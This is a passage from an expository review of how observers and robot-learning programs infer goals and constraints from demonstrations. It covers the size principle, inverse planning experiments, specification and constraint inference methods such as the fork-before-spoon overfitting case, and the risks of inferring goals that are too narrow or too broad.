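| Fits only the broad goal | 0.95/0.50 = 1.9 | 0.05/0.95 = 0.053 | favours broad by 36 to 1 |

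A demonstration that fits both goals favours the narrow one by 10 to 1 whatever the demonstrator's success rate, because the rate cancels out. When a demonstration fits only the broad goal, the strength of the evidence depends on the success rate the observer assumes. If the observer thinks the demonstrator succeeds only 80% of the time, the demonstration favours the broad goal by just 7.6 to 1. An observer who underestimates people's competence will therefore dismiss as mistakes too many of the actions that should have ruled out a narrow goal.

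Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also prove that when nested specifications fit exactly the same demonstrations, the smallest is always the most probable. Adding behaviours to a specification can only make random success more likely, which makes the demonstrations weaker evidence for it. A program can therefore search faster by skipping the larger specifications in each nested chain. In one test, a robot started with the rules that it had to reach a charging tile and avoid lava. From five demonstrations and 930 candidate rules, it correctly inferred that it also had to dry off before recharging if it had stepped in water, and it had to calculate the random success rate for only 172 of the rules.

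The theorem also shows how the method could go wrong. The program treated all the rules as equally plausible at the start and returned only the most probable one. If the list had included "do exactly what one of these five demonstrations did", the program would have returned that rule. The researchers avoided this by considering only rules that a small grammar could generate. As with "powers of two except 32", the likelihood doesn't exclude contrived hypotheses, so something else has to.

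The method can choose a narrow goal that the person often fails to meet, because it estimates a separate success rate for each specification from the demonstrations. Suppose all ten demonstrations satisfy the broad goal above, but only five satisfy the narrow one, which lies inside it. The method still favours the narrow goal by about 4 to 1. Someone who acted at random within the broad goal would meet the narrow one only a tenth of the time, so five out of ten suggests a preference for it. But the right description is probably "fruit, preferably apples". If that isn't one of the candidate specifications, the method chooses "apples" and treats the other five demonstrations as failures.

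### Walking past the near café

Counting outcomes ignores how much effort each one takes. *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Bob, who wants breakfast and can go to a café near his house or one that is out of his way. In the paper's model, a plan's utility is its reward minus its cost, and the probability of choosing a plan rises exponentially with its utility.

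Suppose that walking to the near café reduces utility by 1 point and walking to the far one reduces it by 4, and that each extra point of utility makes a plan e times as likely. If Bob would be happy with either café, he goes to the near one 95.3% of the time. If he wants one café in particular, he goes there every time.

| What Bob does | Probability if any café will do | Evidence for "that café" over "any café" | Evidence if we only count cafés |
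|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the near café | 95.3% | 1.05 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Walks past it to the far café | 4.7% | 21 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

Going to the nearest café does little to distinguish wanting that café from wanting any café, because almost anyone who wanted coffee would go there. It would take 15 such visits to provide as much evidence as counting the options gives for one. Walking past the nearest café to another is strong evidence against "any café", because the nearer one would have served that goal better. This evidence can therefore exceed the usual limit of 2 to 1 for a choice between two options.

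Bob's effort shows that the near café lacked something he wanted, but not how particular he is. Suppose there are two distant cafés, equally far away and both with gardens, and he walks to one of them. This favours "a café with a garden" over "any café" by 11 to 1, but it favours "this very café" over "a café with a garden" by only 2 to 1. Once Bob is closer to the distant café than to the near one, he would keep going whether he wanted a garden or just any café, so the remaining steps don't count as fresh evidence.

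Adults seem to reason this way when they watch a mouse run to some cheese. *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, an earlier study by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, showed 16 people a mouse running to a piece of cheese from four different starting places. All four paths passed through the same unmarked spot, so they fitted both "get to the cheese" and the narrower "get to the cheese by way of that spot". In one condition, the spot was always on a fairly direct route. In the other, from the second path onwards, the mouse went out of its way to pass through it.

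Adults who saw the direct routes kept expecting the mouse to take a direct route from a new starting place. Those who saw the detours expected this too at first, but with each further path they grew more confident that the mouse would pass through the spot, so they were inferring a narrower goal as matching examples accumulated. If people had only counted which paths fit each goal, they would have favoured the narrower goal in both conditions. Confidence grew in the same way in the third maze experiment of 2009, and the inference was stronger when the detours were longer.

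Baker and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gergely and others in which infants saw an adult switch on a light by pressing it with her forehead. A week later, most infants used their own foreheads if her hands had been free, but only a few did if she had been holding a blanket around herself, and the rest used their hands. The infants seemed to treat using her forehead as part of her goal only if she could easily have used her hands.

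A goal can also be narrow because it specifies an order. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues described desires as combinations of places joined by "and", "or" and "then". If Bob visits A and then C, and both orders are equally convenient, two plans satisfy "A and C" but only one satisfies "A then C", so the visit favours "A then C" by 2 to 1. A second day of the same behaviour raises this to 4 to 1. The 33 people in their experiment also favoured the ordered desire, more strongly after two days.

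Across the displays, the model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.92. The correlation was 0.80 for a version that scored desires only by whether they fitted the behaviour and how short their descriptions were. For each display, people rated only the three desires that the full model ranked highest, so the experiment couldn't show whether they had others in mind.

Infants use effort as evidence before their first birthday. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues showed infants a cartoon character that would jump a low barrier but not a medium one to reach a square, and a medium barrier but not a high one to reach a triangle. It reached both equally often, so counting its choices would reveal no preference. When both shapes were later within easy reach, infants looked longer if it chose the square, which suggests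 that they expected it to choose the triangle. Across three experiments, which also used ramps and gaps, the 80 infants looked for an average of 27 seconds when the character chose the less valued shape and 22 seconds when it chose the other. The infants inferred which goal the character valued more, but the experiments did not test how broad they took either goal to be.

### What counts as one way of behaving?

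An obvious objection to any argument from size is that the result depends on how the possibilities are counted. One apple favoured "apples" by 4 to 1 when the assistant counted product lines, but by only 1.4 to 1 when he counted individual pieces of fruit. The partition function has the same problem, because it adds up every possible course of behaviour and so depends on how those courses are listed.

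The problem affects predictions of real behaviour too. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) describes a person choosing between two equally good routes, one to the left and one to the right. The standard model gives each a probability of 50%. If we add two routes almost identical to the right-hand one, the left route's probability falls to 25%, although the person still faces much the same choice.

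They tested this online with 80 people. With one route on each side, 47.5% chose the left. With one on the left and three on the right, 41% did, whereas the standard model predicted 23%. A corrected model, which gives each route less weight if many others resemble it, predicted 47.5%. Only 37 people saw the larger set of routes, but their choices differed significantly from the standard prediction but not from the corrected one. People evidently don't treat near-duplicates as separate options, so an observer who counts them separately will misjudge how broad a goal is. Duplicates that satisfy only the broad goal make the narrow goal look too probable, and duplicates that satisfy both make it look too improbable.

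One reply to the objection is that the available actions provide a measure of size. In the formula of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, a goal's size is the chance that random action would achieve it in the actual environment. Suppose a random shopper stops at one of the shop's 100 bins and takes whatever is there. The shopper has a 5% chance of taking an apple and a 20% chance of taking some fruit, so the fruit goal is four times as large as the apple goal, however many pieces each bin holds. An engineer can estimate such rates by simulation. If the shop moves the apples next to the door, random shoppers will take them more often, and buying one will become weaker evidence of wanting apples, as it should.

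This answers only part of the objection, because someone still has to define random action. If the random shopper is equally likely to grab any piece of fruit, the ratio is 1.4 again. The ratio also depends on the length of the demonstration. Suppose a demonstration allows five independent attempts at each of the two goals that random action achieves 50% and 5% of the time. Random action would then achieve the broad goal 97% of the time and the narrow one 23% of the time, and the ratio would fall from 10 to 4.3.

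So the reply moves the choice from how to divide up outcomes to how to describe actions. This is still an improvement, because a description of actions predicts what people will do, and researchers can test those predictions against people's choices, as Bobu and colleagues did. A list of outcomes gives no way to decide whether to count pieces or product lines.

### When nobody lists the goals in advance

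The examples so far compare a few goals written down beforehand, but people's real goals are much more varied. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) mentions Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. An observer who saw him drive past empty spaces near the door could soon rule out "any space will do", but could infer his real goal only if they thought of it as a possibility.

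Davidson and colleagues represent a goal as a short computer program that takes a record of what someone did and returns a score. The program specifies which events to look for, in what order, and how many points each is worth. Such programs can express goals that a set of end states can't, such as throwing a ball into a bin without stepping off the rug. The researchers asked people to invent games in a simulated bedroom full of toys and translated 98 of the games into programs. Five structures made up almost half of the programs' content, but half of the 126 different structures appeared only once. A fixed list of structures would therefore cover the ordinary parts of people's goals but miss many of the unusual ones.

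Davidson, Todd and colleagues later used such programs to infer goals in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*. People played a game in which they launched a ball at bins, conveyor belts and portals. They invented goals for the game and then demonstrated them. Each launch had one of 100 strengths and one of 360 angles, so the researchers could score all 36,000 possible shots under each goal. They gave credit to near misses, converted the scores to probabilities with the exponential formula, and asked which of several goals best explained a person's shots.

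The method needs no approximation to the partition function and has no prior over goals, so any preference between goals comes from the likelihood. Across 354 goals, it picked the right one more often than chance when choosing among two to eight candidates. But each shot was weak evidence. Based on the reported fit, the true goal typically made a person's shot only two to two and a half times as probable as it would be under random launching. People missed, and some may have deliberately shown a range of outcomes, whereas the model assumes they always aimed for the best score. With a planner this noisy, the method favours narrow goals only mildly.

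Observers who aren't given a list of possible goals must also come up with candidates. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied this by having 100 people watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess which word the person was spelling. Between 145 and 807 English words were possible in each round. In the researchers' model, an observer thinks of words that would complete the letters already stacked, then uses inverse planning to discard those that would make the builder's actions wasteful. Suppose "i" sits on top of "nk", and "pink" comes to mind. If the builder then puts "t" on top of the "p" block, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the builder would have to move the "t" again to free the "p".

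This model scored 0.35 for overlap with people's guesses, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it kept two candidate words at a time. Checking every possible word scored 0.31, and guessing without inverse planning scored at most 0.32. Two groups of people scored 0.44 against each other. The gaps between the models are small, but people clearly did better than guessing alone when they needed to notice that an action made no sense for a tempting word. The task suggests that people weigh up only a handful of goals at once, but it doesn't show whether they prefer narrow goals, because each word is a single outcome.

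Robots can use language models to suggest candidate goals. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that keeps an open-ended range of possible goals and asks the person a question when the answer would be worth the interruption. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025), a model trained on images and text used one to three demonstrations to write programs describing what the person was trying to do. A planner then scored each program by how sensible the demonstrations would have been if that program were right, and the model used the scores to write better programs. This raised the success rate on new scenes by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three, compared with planning from the model's suggestions alone.

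In one task, the person puts utensils into a pot upright and in order of size. "Put the utensils in the pot" also fits everything the person does, but it allows many other orders and positions. Part of the planner's score measures how specific a program's constraints are, so a program that includes the order and position can gain from each demonstration that follows them, but only if the language model proposes that program.

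## What happened when the preference was built into systems that learn from demonstrations?

People who demonstrate a task do many things that the task doesn't require. A program that favours narrow goals has to separate these habits from the requirements, and the size principle doesn't do that. Robotics researchers met this problem in the late 2010s, when they began building the preference into systems that learn from demonstrations. One of their methods infers the rules of a task, and another infers what people avoid. Both methods found real requirements but also inferred some that did not exist.

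### Rules made of clauses

Shah, Kamath and colleagues first published their method in 2018 and extended it in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019). Their program infers a task's specification from people's demonstrations. The specification consists of clauses joined by "and", which the program selects from a list of possible clauses. A clause can require that something always holds (the centrepiece is never touched), that something eventually happens (the bowl ends up on the table), or that one thing comes before another (the large plate before the small one).

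Each clause is either true or false of a demonstration, so N clauses have 2^N possible patterns. Shah and colleagues treat all these patterns as equally likely by default. Only the pattern in which every clause is true satisfies the rule, so the probability of satisfying it by chance is 1 in 2^N. A demonstration that fits the rule therefore gets a likelihood proportional to 2^N, and one that breaks it gets a small fixed value. Adding a clause that the demonstration also satisfies doubles the likelihood. After ten such demonstrations, the longer rule's likelihood is 1,024 times that of the shorter one. Shah and colleagues say that the size principle inspired this design.

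This amounts to the random-success calculation of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, with a coin toss for each clause instead of a simulation. The program therefore needs no information about the environment, but the estimate can be poor. Suppose a rule fixes the complete order of eight objects. The program treats each pair as a separate clause, so it multiplies 28 coin tosses and estimates the chance of random success at 1 in 268 million. The actual chance of placing the objects in the right order at random is 1 in 40,320. Each demonstration therefore favours the rule over 6,000 times more strongly than it should.

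To see what the doubling contributed, Shah and colleagues also ran the program with a likelihood that ignores size, giving the same value to every rule that fits a demonstration, as under weak sampling. In a simulated task, an agent visited four places in a fixed order while avoiding five threats. With the size-blind likelihood, the program assigned high probability to rules that were plausible from the start and that no demonstration broke. These tended to be simple and uninformative, since a rule that requires very little is hard to break. With the doubling, the program recovered the full rule better and concentrated probability on fewer candidates as it received more demonstrations.

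In another simulated task, the agent had to visit five places in any order. Despite the doubling, the program rated the true rule most probable when given ten or more demonstrations, rather than inferring a required order. This is expected if the agent varies its route at random, because a given pair of places would appear in the same order in all ten demonstrations only once in 512 tries, and there are only ten pairs. Varied demonstrations protect against an over-narrow rule, but people who repeat a familiar task may not vary it much.

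### The fork before the spoon

Shah and colleagues then collected 71 demonstrations from six people laying a real dinner table. Which of the eight pieces they needed depended on the food. The true rule was to keep both wrists away from the centrepiece, put out every piece the meal called for, and place the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order.

The rule the program inferred depended on its prior. One prior assumed that the ordered steps form separate chains, and under it the true rule was always among the five most probable. The other allowed branching orders and favoured long sequences. Under that prior, with all 71 demonstrations, the most probable rule was the true rule plus a requirement to place the fork before the spoon. Four of the demonstrations broke that added requirement.

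A strict version of the size principle would have dropped the clause at the first violation. Shah and colleagues used a milder penalty, in which one demonstration that breaks a rule cancels four that fit it. Before the prior is counted, a clause therefore gains support whenever people comply more than 80% of the time. People put the fork first in 67 of the 71 demonstrations, or 94%. Each of the 67 doubles the odds in favour of the fork clause, and the four exceptions cancel 16 of those doublings. The remaining 51 favour the clause by about two million billion to one. This figure assumes the penalty is exactly four to one, although it also varies with the number of clauses a task could have. Even so, a modest prior against extra clauses could have done little to offset the evidence.

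A harsher penalty would not have solved the problem. The program would have rejected the fork clause only if one violation cancelled at least 17 demonstrations that fit it. It would then also have rejected any genuine requirement that people broke more than about once in 18 attempts. No single setting can separate a strong habit from a requirement that people sometimes forget, because both produce the same record.

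The program also counted each of the 71 demonstrations as separate evidence, though only six people gave them, about twelve each. If each person had a settled habit, the evidence is closer to six observations than to 71. All six would prefer the fork first by chance one time in 64, so their agreement is weak grounds for a rule when there are 28 pairs of pieces to check. Some of the 67 may not be evidence, because the clause holds automatically for any meal that doesn't call for a fork.

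Shah and colleagues class the fork clause as an "extra" order rather than an incorrect one, since a robot that follows it still lays the table properly. That is fair for a robot working alone, but they also wanted a system that could judge whether others had done the task correctly. With this clause, the system would reject four of the 71 correct demonstrations.

Showing the program some failures did not solve the problem either. In a third test, an expert marked 24 simulated air-combat missions as successes or failures on each of three objectives. One objective was to lose no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft. The program's best rule for it included the right limit on losses, but also required the friendly side to release its weapons and to shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters. Neither was necessary. Shah and colleagues explain that both often happened in missions that met the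 objective. Only a mission that succeeds without meeting an extra requirement can show that the requirement is unnecessary, because a rule that is too strict still correctly counts failed missions as failures.

The rules were still useful. On missions it had not seen, the program agreed with the expert better than neural networks trained on the same data. It scored 0.67 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect, while the networks scored 0.48 to 0.53. The networks tended to predict whichever outcome was most common in their training data. They did poorly even on the missions they had trained on, so Shah and colleagues suggest that the small number of missions was not the only reason. People could also read the program's rules and spot the clauses that didn't belong, which would be much harder with a neural network.

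### Inferring what people avoid

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer constraints instead of requirements. They assume the observer already knows the person's main aim, such as reaching a door by a short route, and wants to find out what the person avoids on the way. To do this, they look for behaviour that the aim makes likely but that is absent from the demonstrations.

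The method follows from the maximum-entropy model. A set of constraints C gives every behaviour that breaks it a probability of zero. The others keep their usual exponentials, but the partition function now adds up only the behaviours that C allows:

P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) ÷ Z(C) if ξ breaks no constraint in C, and 0 otherwise

For N independent demonstrations, we multiply N such terms. The reward function is known, so the constraints don't change the numerators, only Z(C). The best C is therefore the one that makes Z(C) smallest without ruling out any demonstration.

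Suppose a person would break the constraint with probability p if it were not in force. Removing the behaviours that break it multiplies the partition function Z(C) by 1 − p. Each demonstration then favours the constraint over no constraint by 1/(1 − p) to 1, and N demonstrations favour it by that ratio to the power N. This is the size principle with each behaviour weighted by its probability without the constraint. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces*, later proved the same relation for smooth motion. They estimate p by simulating many unconstrained attempts and measuring the fraction that break the constraint.

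For example, suppose that if people could cross a living room however they liked, 60% would step on the rug and 1% would cut through a far corner. A robot watches three people cross by different routes, and none of them steps on the rug or cuts through the corner. The table is based on the assumptions that nobody would do both and that 3% of unconstrained walkers would take one of the three observed routes.

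| What the robot takes to be forbidden | Share of free walkers ruled out | Evidence from one crossing | Evidence from three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The far corner | 1% | 1.01 to 1 | 1.03 to 1 |
| The rug | 60% | 2.5 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| The rug and the corner | 61% | 2.6 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| Everything but the three observed routes | 97% | 33 to 1 | 37,000 to 1 |

The first two rows show the method's appeal. The robot learns a lot from people who go round the rug and almost nothing from people who stay out of a corner they had no reason to enter.

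The size principle can make a learner permissive or restrictive, depending on whether its examples show violations or permitted behaviour. In the studies of moral rules, Nichols and colleagues gave people examples of violations, so the principle favoured a narrow prohibition. Scobee and Sastry's program receives only examples of permitted behaviour, so the principle favours a small set of permitted behaviours, which means a broad prohibition.

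### Forbidding everything unseen

The last row of the table shows the danger. Adding a prohibition that no demonstration breaks can only shrink the partition function, so it can never lower the likelihood. Scobee and Sastry warn that a search over all possible constraints will therefore always end up forbidding every action that the demonstrations did not contain. A robot that learned from three people crossing a room could only repeat what they did.

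They started with a uniform prior over constraints, so nothing in the calculation discouraged overfitting. They describe several ways to change that. One is to restrict the search to a library of plausible constraints based on knowledge of the task. Another is to add a penalty for every state, action or feature that the program forbids, but the program would then have to compare every combination of prohibitions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially.

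Scobee and Sastry used a procedure that needs less computation. Their program adds one simple prohibition at a time, choosing whichever rules out the most behaviour that it predicts but that does not appear in the demonstrations. It then updates its predictions and repeats the step. This greedy search can miss the best combination, but they prove that two prohibitions chosen this way rule out at least 75% as much predicted behaviour as the best pair would. With more prohibitions the guarantee weakens, but it never falls below about 63%.

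After each step, the program measures how far its predictions are from the observed behaviour, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It stops when the next prohibition would reduce this divergence by no more than a set threshold, which was 0.1 in the main tests. For a prohibition that no demonstration breaks, the reduction is the natural logarithm of 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the currently predicted behaviour that the prohibition would rule out. With a threshold of 0.1, the program therefore doesn't add any prohibition that would rule out less than about 9.5% of that behaviour. In the living room example, it would forbid the rug but not the corner.

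The threshold does not change with the number of demonstrations. Under the plain size principle, a thousand crossings would put the odds that even the corner is forbidden at 23,000 to 1. With the threshold, more demonstrations help by giving people more chances to do something harmless that the program might otherwise have forbidden.

### A grid and an obstacle

Scobee and Sastry first tested the program on a 9-by-9 grid. A simulated agent had to take a short path from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, under hidden constraints on where it could go, which moves it could make and which marked squares it could use. From 100 demonstrations, the program found constraints of all three types, and all the ones it found were real, but it missed some. For instance, it missed the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading right would rarely make that move even if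 it were allowed.

They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations. The program inferred more false constraints when the threshold was lower and fewer when it had more demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, it matched the observed behaviour closely even though many of its constraints were false, so a close match is poor evidence that the constraints are right.

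The second test used 16 volunteers, who walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into squares a foot wide and learned what ordinary walking looks like from people crossing the same space when it was empty. They then used the program to infer what had changed. It correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but marked only some of the obstacle's squares, because forbidding those already made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three squares of clear floor.

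Chance alone could produce errors like these. Suppose a free walker would cross a certain square 10% of the time, just enough to pass the threshold. If each of the 16 volunteers walked once, the chance that all of them would miss it is 18.5%. With many such squares on the floor, we would expect a few false constraints. With 100 demonstrations, as on the grid, the chance falls to about 1 in 38,000. People may also have differed systematically from the model, for example by staying farther from the obstacle than they needed to.

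Scobee and Sastry's program could not have made the fork-and-spoon error, because it drops a constraint as soon as one demonstration breaks it. But it would also drop a real rule against stepping on the rug after one careless step. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this and suggest that later work should allow for occasional violations.

### How later methods hold the constraints back

This work grew into a field called inverse constrained reinforcement learning. Its programs usually alternate between learning to do the task under the current constraints and changing the constraints wherever the result differs from what the experts did. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) replaced the list of squares and moves with a neural network that estimates whether each action is allowed. This made the method usable for complicated robots but removed the protection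 of a short list, because a neural network can forbid almost any pattern of behaviour. They therefore added a penalty that pushes the network towards classifying actions as allowed unless the demonstrations indicate otherwise.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls forbidding everything that experts did not visit a "trivial solution". It describes the whole problem as ill-posed, because many different constraints can explain the same behaviour equally well. The likelihood favours more prohibitions, so the usual response, which Anwar and colleagues adopted, is for the designer to add a separate preference for fewer. How restrictive the robot ends up being depends on the balance between the two, which somebody has to set.

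Some methods use soft constraints, which limit how much a person does something on average instead of banning it outright. This leaves room for slips and for noise in the environment. It would help with the careless step on the rug but not, by itself, with the fork, because a habit that people keep 94% of the time would fit a soft constraint very well.

A hard prohibition can also be too strong even when it covers the right thing. In an example from the survey by Liu and colleagues, a route through a certain spot scores 10 and a detour scores 9, and experts always take the detour. The spot may be forbidden, or the experts may just dislike it enough to give up one point. Suppose they dislike it enough to give up 1.5 points, and that in a new setting the detour scores only 8 while the other route still scores 10. The experts would now go through the spot, because 10 minus 1.5 is 8.5, but a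 robot that had inferred a prohibition would still take the detour. The demonstrations show only that avoiding the spot is worth at least one point to the experts, whereas a prohibition means avoiding it however many points that loses. Liu and colleagues present this as a difference in how the two readings generalise, and a designer may well want the prohibition if the spot is dangerous.

Other methods track uncertainty instead of settling on one set of constraints. Bayesian versions estimate the probability that each action is allowed, so they can distinguish an action that experts clearly avoided from one that there is little evidence about. A 2024 method by Subramanian and colleagues lets the designer choose a confidence level, then looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that level of confidence. The method deliberately errs on the side of restriction, but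 its uncertainty shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, and designers can use the method to decide when they have collected enough.

Lindner and colleagues (2024) deliberately adopt a version of the "trivial solution". They describe each course of behaviour by its average features and count as safe only the demonstrated behaviours and mixtures of them. With a single feature, this is Tenenbaum's MIN rule. If the demonstrators' average speeds ranged from 30 to 50 kilometres an hour, the robot may average 40 but not 25 or 55. The method doesn't require knowledge of what the demonstrators were trying to achieve, so a mistake about their aims can't produce false constraints. But Liu and colleagues point out that a robot confined to what experts have already done may perform very badly on a new task.

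A more promising remedy is to watch people do several tasks that share the same constraints. People crossing the living room never go into the far corner, but someone watering the plants does, which shows that the corner is allowed. They all stay off the rug. Kim and colleagues (2023) used this idea in a method that also limits the search to a reasonable class of constraints. Multi-task evidence supplies the variety that was missing from the dinner table, without a penalty that someone has to tune. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopts the same approach to learn safety limits for controlling robots.

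### Tests from 2026

The methods still sometimes restrict too much and sometimes too little. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, trace some of the over-restriction to the way many programs judge a whole course of behaviour, which is to multiply together the probabilities that each step is allowed. If a robot takes 100 steps and the program gives each a 99% chance of being allowed, the product is only 37%, so a long, safe journey can be rated more likely than not to break a rule. A single unfamiliar step can also make the whole journey look unsafe.

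The SafeQIL method estimates how closely each situation resembles those in the demonstrations, rather than inferring explicit constraints. It keeps the value it assigns to an unfamiliar situation from exceeding that of the nearest familiar ones. The robot can still pass through an unfamiliar place, but it has an incentive to return to familiar ground.

The method was tested on four simulated tasks, with 40 demonstrations of each by people using a keyboard. The table compares it with a program that knows nothing about the constraints, and with VICRL, one of the Bayesian methods in the survey. Each entry gives the task reward (higher is better), then the safety cost (lower is better).

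| Task | People | No constraints | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | 21.9 / 63 | 5.3 / 34 |
| Circling inside a boundary | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 26.3 / 5 | 27.1 / 29 |
| Pressing buttons with a car | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | −14.1 / 35 | −3.8 / 70 |
| Pushing an object with a car | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | −9.1 / 56 | −0.6 / 57 |

Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that VICRL tends to restrict the robot so much that it fails at complex tasks, and the results of the two car tasks fit that conclusion. But VICRL was too lax in the first task, where it had a higher safety cost than the unconstrained program, and about right in the second, where it came close to human performance. Low reward is only indirect evidence of over-restriction, since a program can also fail because it trained badly. SafeQIL also lost points in both car tasks,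 and with three training runs per method the results varied widely. No method came close to human performance on both reward and safety cost in more than one task.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use a stricter test for what to treat as forbidden. Their program makes small random changes to a short stretch of an expert's behaviour and predicts the results with a model it has learned of how the robot moves. It treats a changed version as forbidden only if that version would have earned more reward than the expert did, because an expert who passed up something better probably had a reason. The program does not count the expert's failure to choose an alternative that was no better as evidence of a constraint.

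They prove that this reasoning is valid if the expert's behaviour is the best that the constraints allow and the program predicts rewards correctly, including those that come after the short stretch ends. Under these conditions, any alternative with a higher reward must break a constraint. Otherwise the expert could have done better by following it, which contradicts the first assumption. The proof doesn't show which step breaks the constraint. In practice, the program raises its estimate for the whole stretch, so the estimate can also rise for steps that broke no constraint.

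In four simulated mazes, the regions that the program marked as unsafe overlapped the true ones with an average score of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. The best earlier method that learns from a fixed set of recordings scored 0.43, although it also had recordings of behaviour that might have broken the rules. Zhang and colleagues marked the 15% of each maze that each method rated most dangerous, so the comparison tests whether the methods put the constraints in the right place, but not whether they forbid too much.

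Their tests on five simulated robots give better evidence about over-restriction, because an over-restricted robot earns little reward. The new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with the same earlier method. It earned more reward on two of the robots and somewhat less on the other three. On one four-legged robot, violations fell from about 88 steps in every 1,000 to about 3, while the reward fell by a tenth. So a program can become much safer without forbidding everything it hasn't seen, at least when its experts are close to optimal and it has been given their goal.

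Ordinary people don't reliably meet either condition. If a distracted person walks round three sides of a room, a program that assumes they are an expert will infer that the shorter route is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry's model allows for such lapses by giving worse routes a lower probability instead of ruling them out. The newer method gains precision by assuming that people make few such lapses, and Zhang and colleagues tested it on computer-generated demonstrations.

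## What goes wrong when an inferred goal is too narrow or too broad?

Some of the programs that learned from demonstrations added requirements that the task didn't have, such as the fork coming before the spoon, while others broke rules that people had kept. An inferred goal is too narrow if it leaves out outcomes the person would accept, and too broad if it includes outcomes the person would reject. An assistant who wrongly believes that a customer wants only apples buys nothing when the apples have sold out, although a pear would have done. An assistant who wrongly believes that any fruit will do may bring pears to someone who is making an apple pie.

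### When the goal is too narrow

An inferred goal is often too narrow because it is based on behaviour that came from habit, a lack of options or a passing circumstance, and had little to do with what the person wants. Suppose a commuter drives to work through the back streets for two weeks because the main road is closed for repairs. Her car records the ten trips but not the closure. If the car assumes that both routes were open, and that a driver with no preference would take each half the time, the trips favour "she wants the back streets" over "she has no preference" by 1,024 to 1. But she had only one route, so the trips are no evidence of a preference. The mistake does no harm until the main road reopens and the car keeps taking her through the back streets.

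A system can also create the circumstances that mislead it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts, sees them buy the product and concludes that they really like it.

Another cause is mistaking a means for an end. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, imagines a woman called Miriam who gets a flu jab. A system that uses inverse reinforcement learning might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, when all she wants is to avoid the flu. The paper proposes a formula that keeps the two apart. With V(o) for the total value of an outcome o to a person, and r(o) for what it is worth in itself:

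V(o) = r(o) + (the sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that o affects)

Impact(o, x) is how much better the person expects things to go, as far as x is concerned, if o happens than if it doesn't. Suppose catching the flu would be 100 points worse for Miriam than avoiding it, and the jab cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. The jab is then worth 6 points to her, all from its impact. If this year's vaccine doesn't work against the circulating strain, her risk is 10% either way and the jab is worth nothing. A system that had recorded vaccination as her goal would still book the appointment and would have no reason to suggest a mask instead.

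The size principle can encourage this mistake, because a means is narrower than the end it serves. If Miriam had four equally convenient ways of avoiding the flu, each jab would favour "be vaccinated" over "avoid the flu" by 4 to 1. Under inverse planning, a jab is weaker evidence for the narrower goal when it is clearly the easiest way to avoid the flu, just as Bob's trips to the nearest café were weak evidence that he wanted that café in particular.

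### Values that never show up in behaviour

People have many preferences that they never get a chance to show. De Font-Reaulx doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, but has never had to avoid one there. A system could interpret every action it has seen correctly and still fail to infer this preference. The paper calls this the value generalisation problem. It can make the inferred goal too narrow, by leaving out things the person would welcome, or too broad, by failing to rule out things the person would hate.

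The problem gets worse as a system can do more. A program that only picks the next song needs to know someone's taste in music, but one that could change much more of the world would need to know how people value outcomes that have never happened.

Data about other people can fill some of the gaps. Spotify, for example, uses such data to predict whether a listener will enjoy a band they have never heard. But de Font-Reaulx argues that this works poorly for values that depend heavily on someone's personal situation, and can't work for outcomes without precedent. De Font-Reaulx proposes inferring values from other values instead. We can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because we assume they value their health and a scorpion threatens it. By the same reasoning, we can predict that people would hate a new kind of catastrophe, even though nobody has reacted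 to one.

This seems right for scorpions and catastrophes, where nearly everyone's basic values support the same preference. It is less helpful for values that don't derive from anything more basic, such as a taste for coriander, though data about other people may help there. It also leaves open how far to look for the end behind a means. Miriam may have had the jab to protect her grandmother or because her employer required it, and these motives imply different things about what else she would want. De Font-Reaulx also raises the case of a smoker who wrongly believes that smoking is nearly harmless and would stop if they knew the truth. The formula gives the value that the smoker places on cigarettes, but it doesn't settle whether a machine should help the smoker get them. The paper proposes the formula and argues for it philosophically, but doesn't test a system that works this way.

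### A blunder or a wish?

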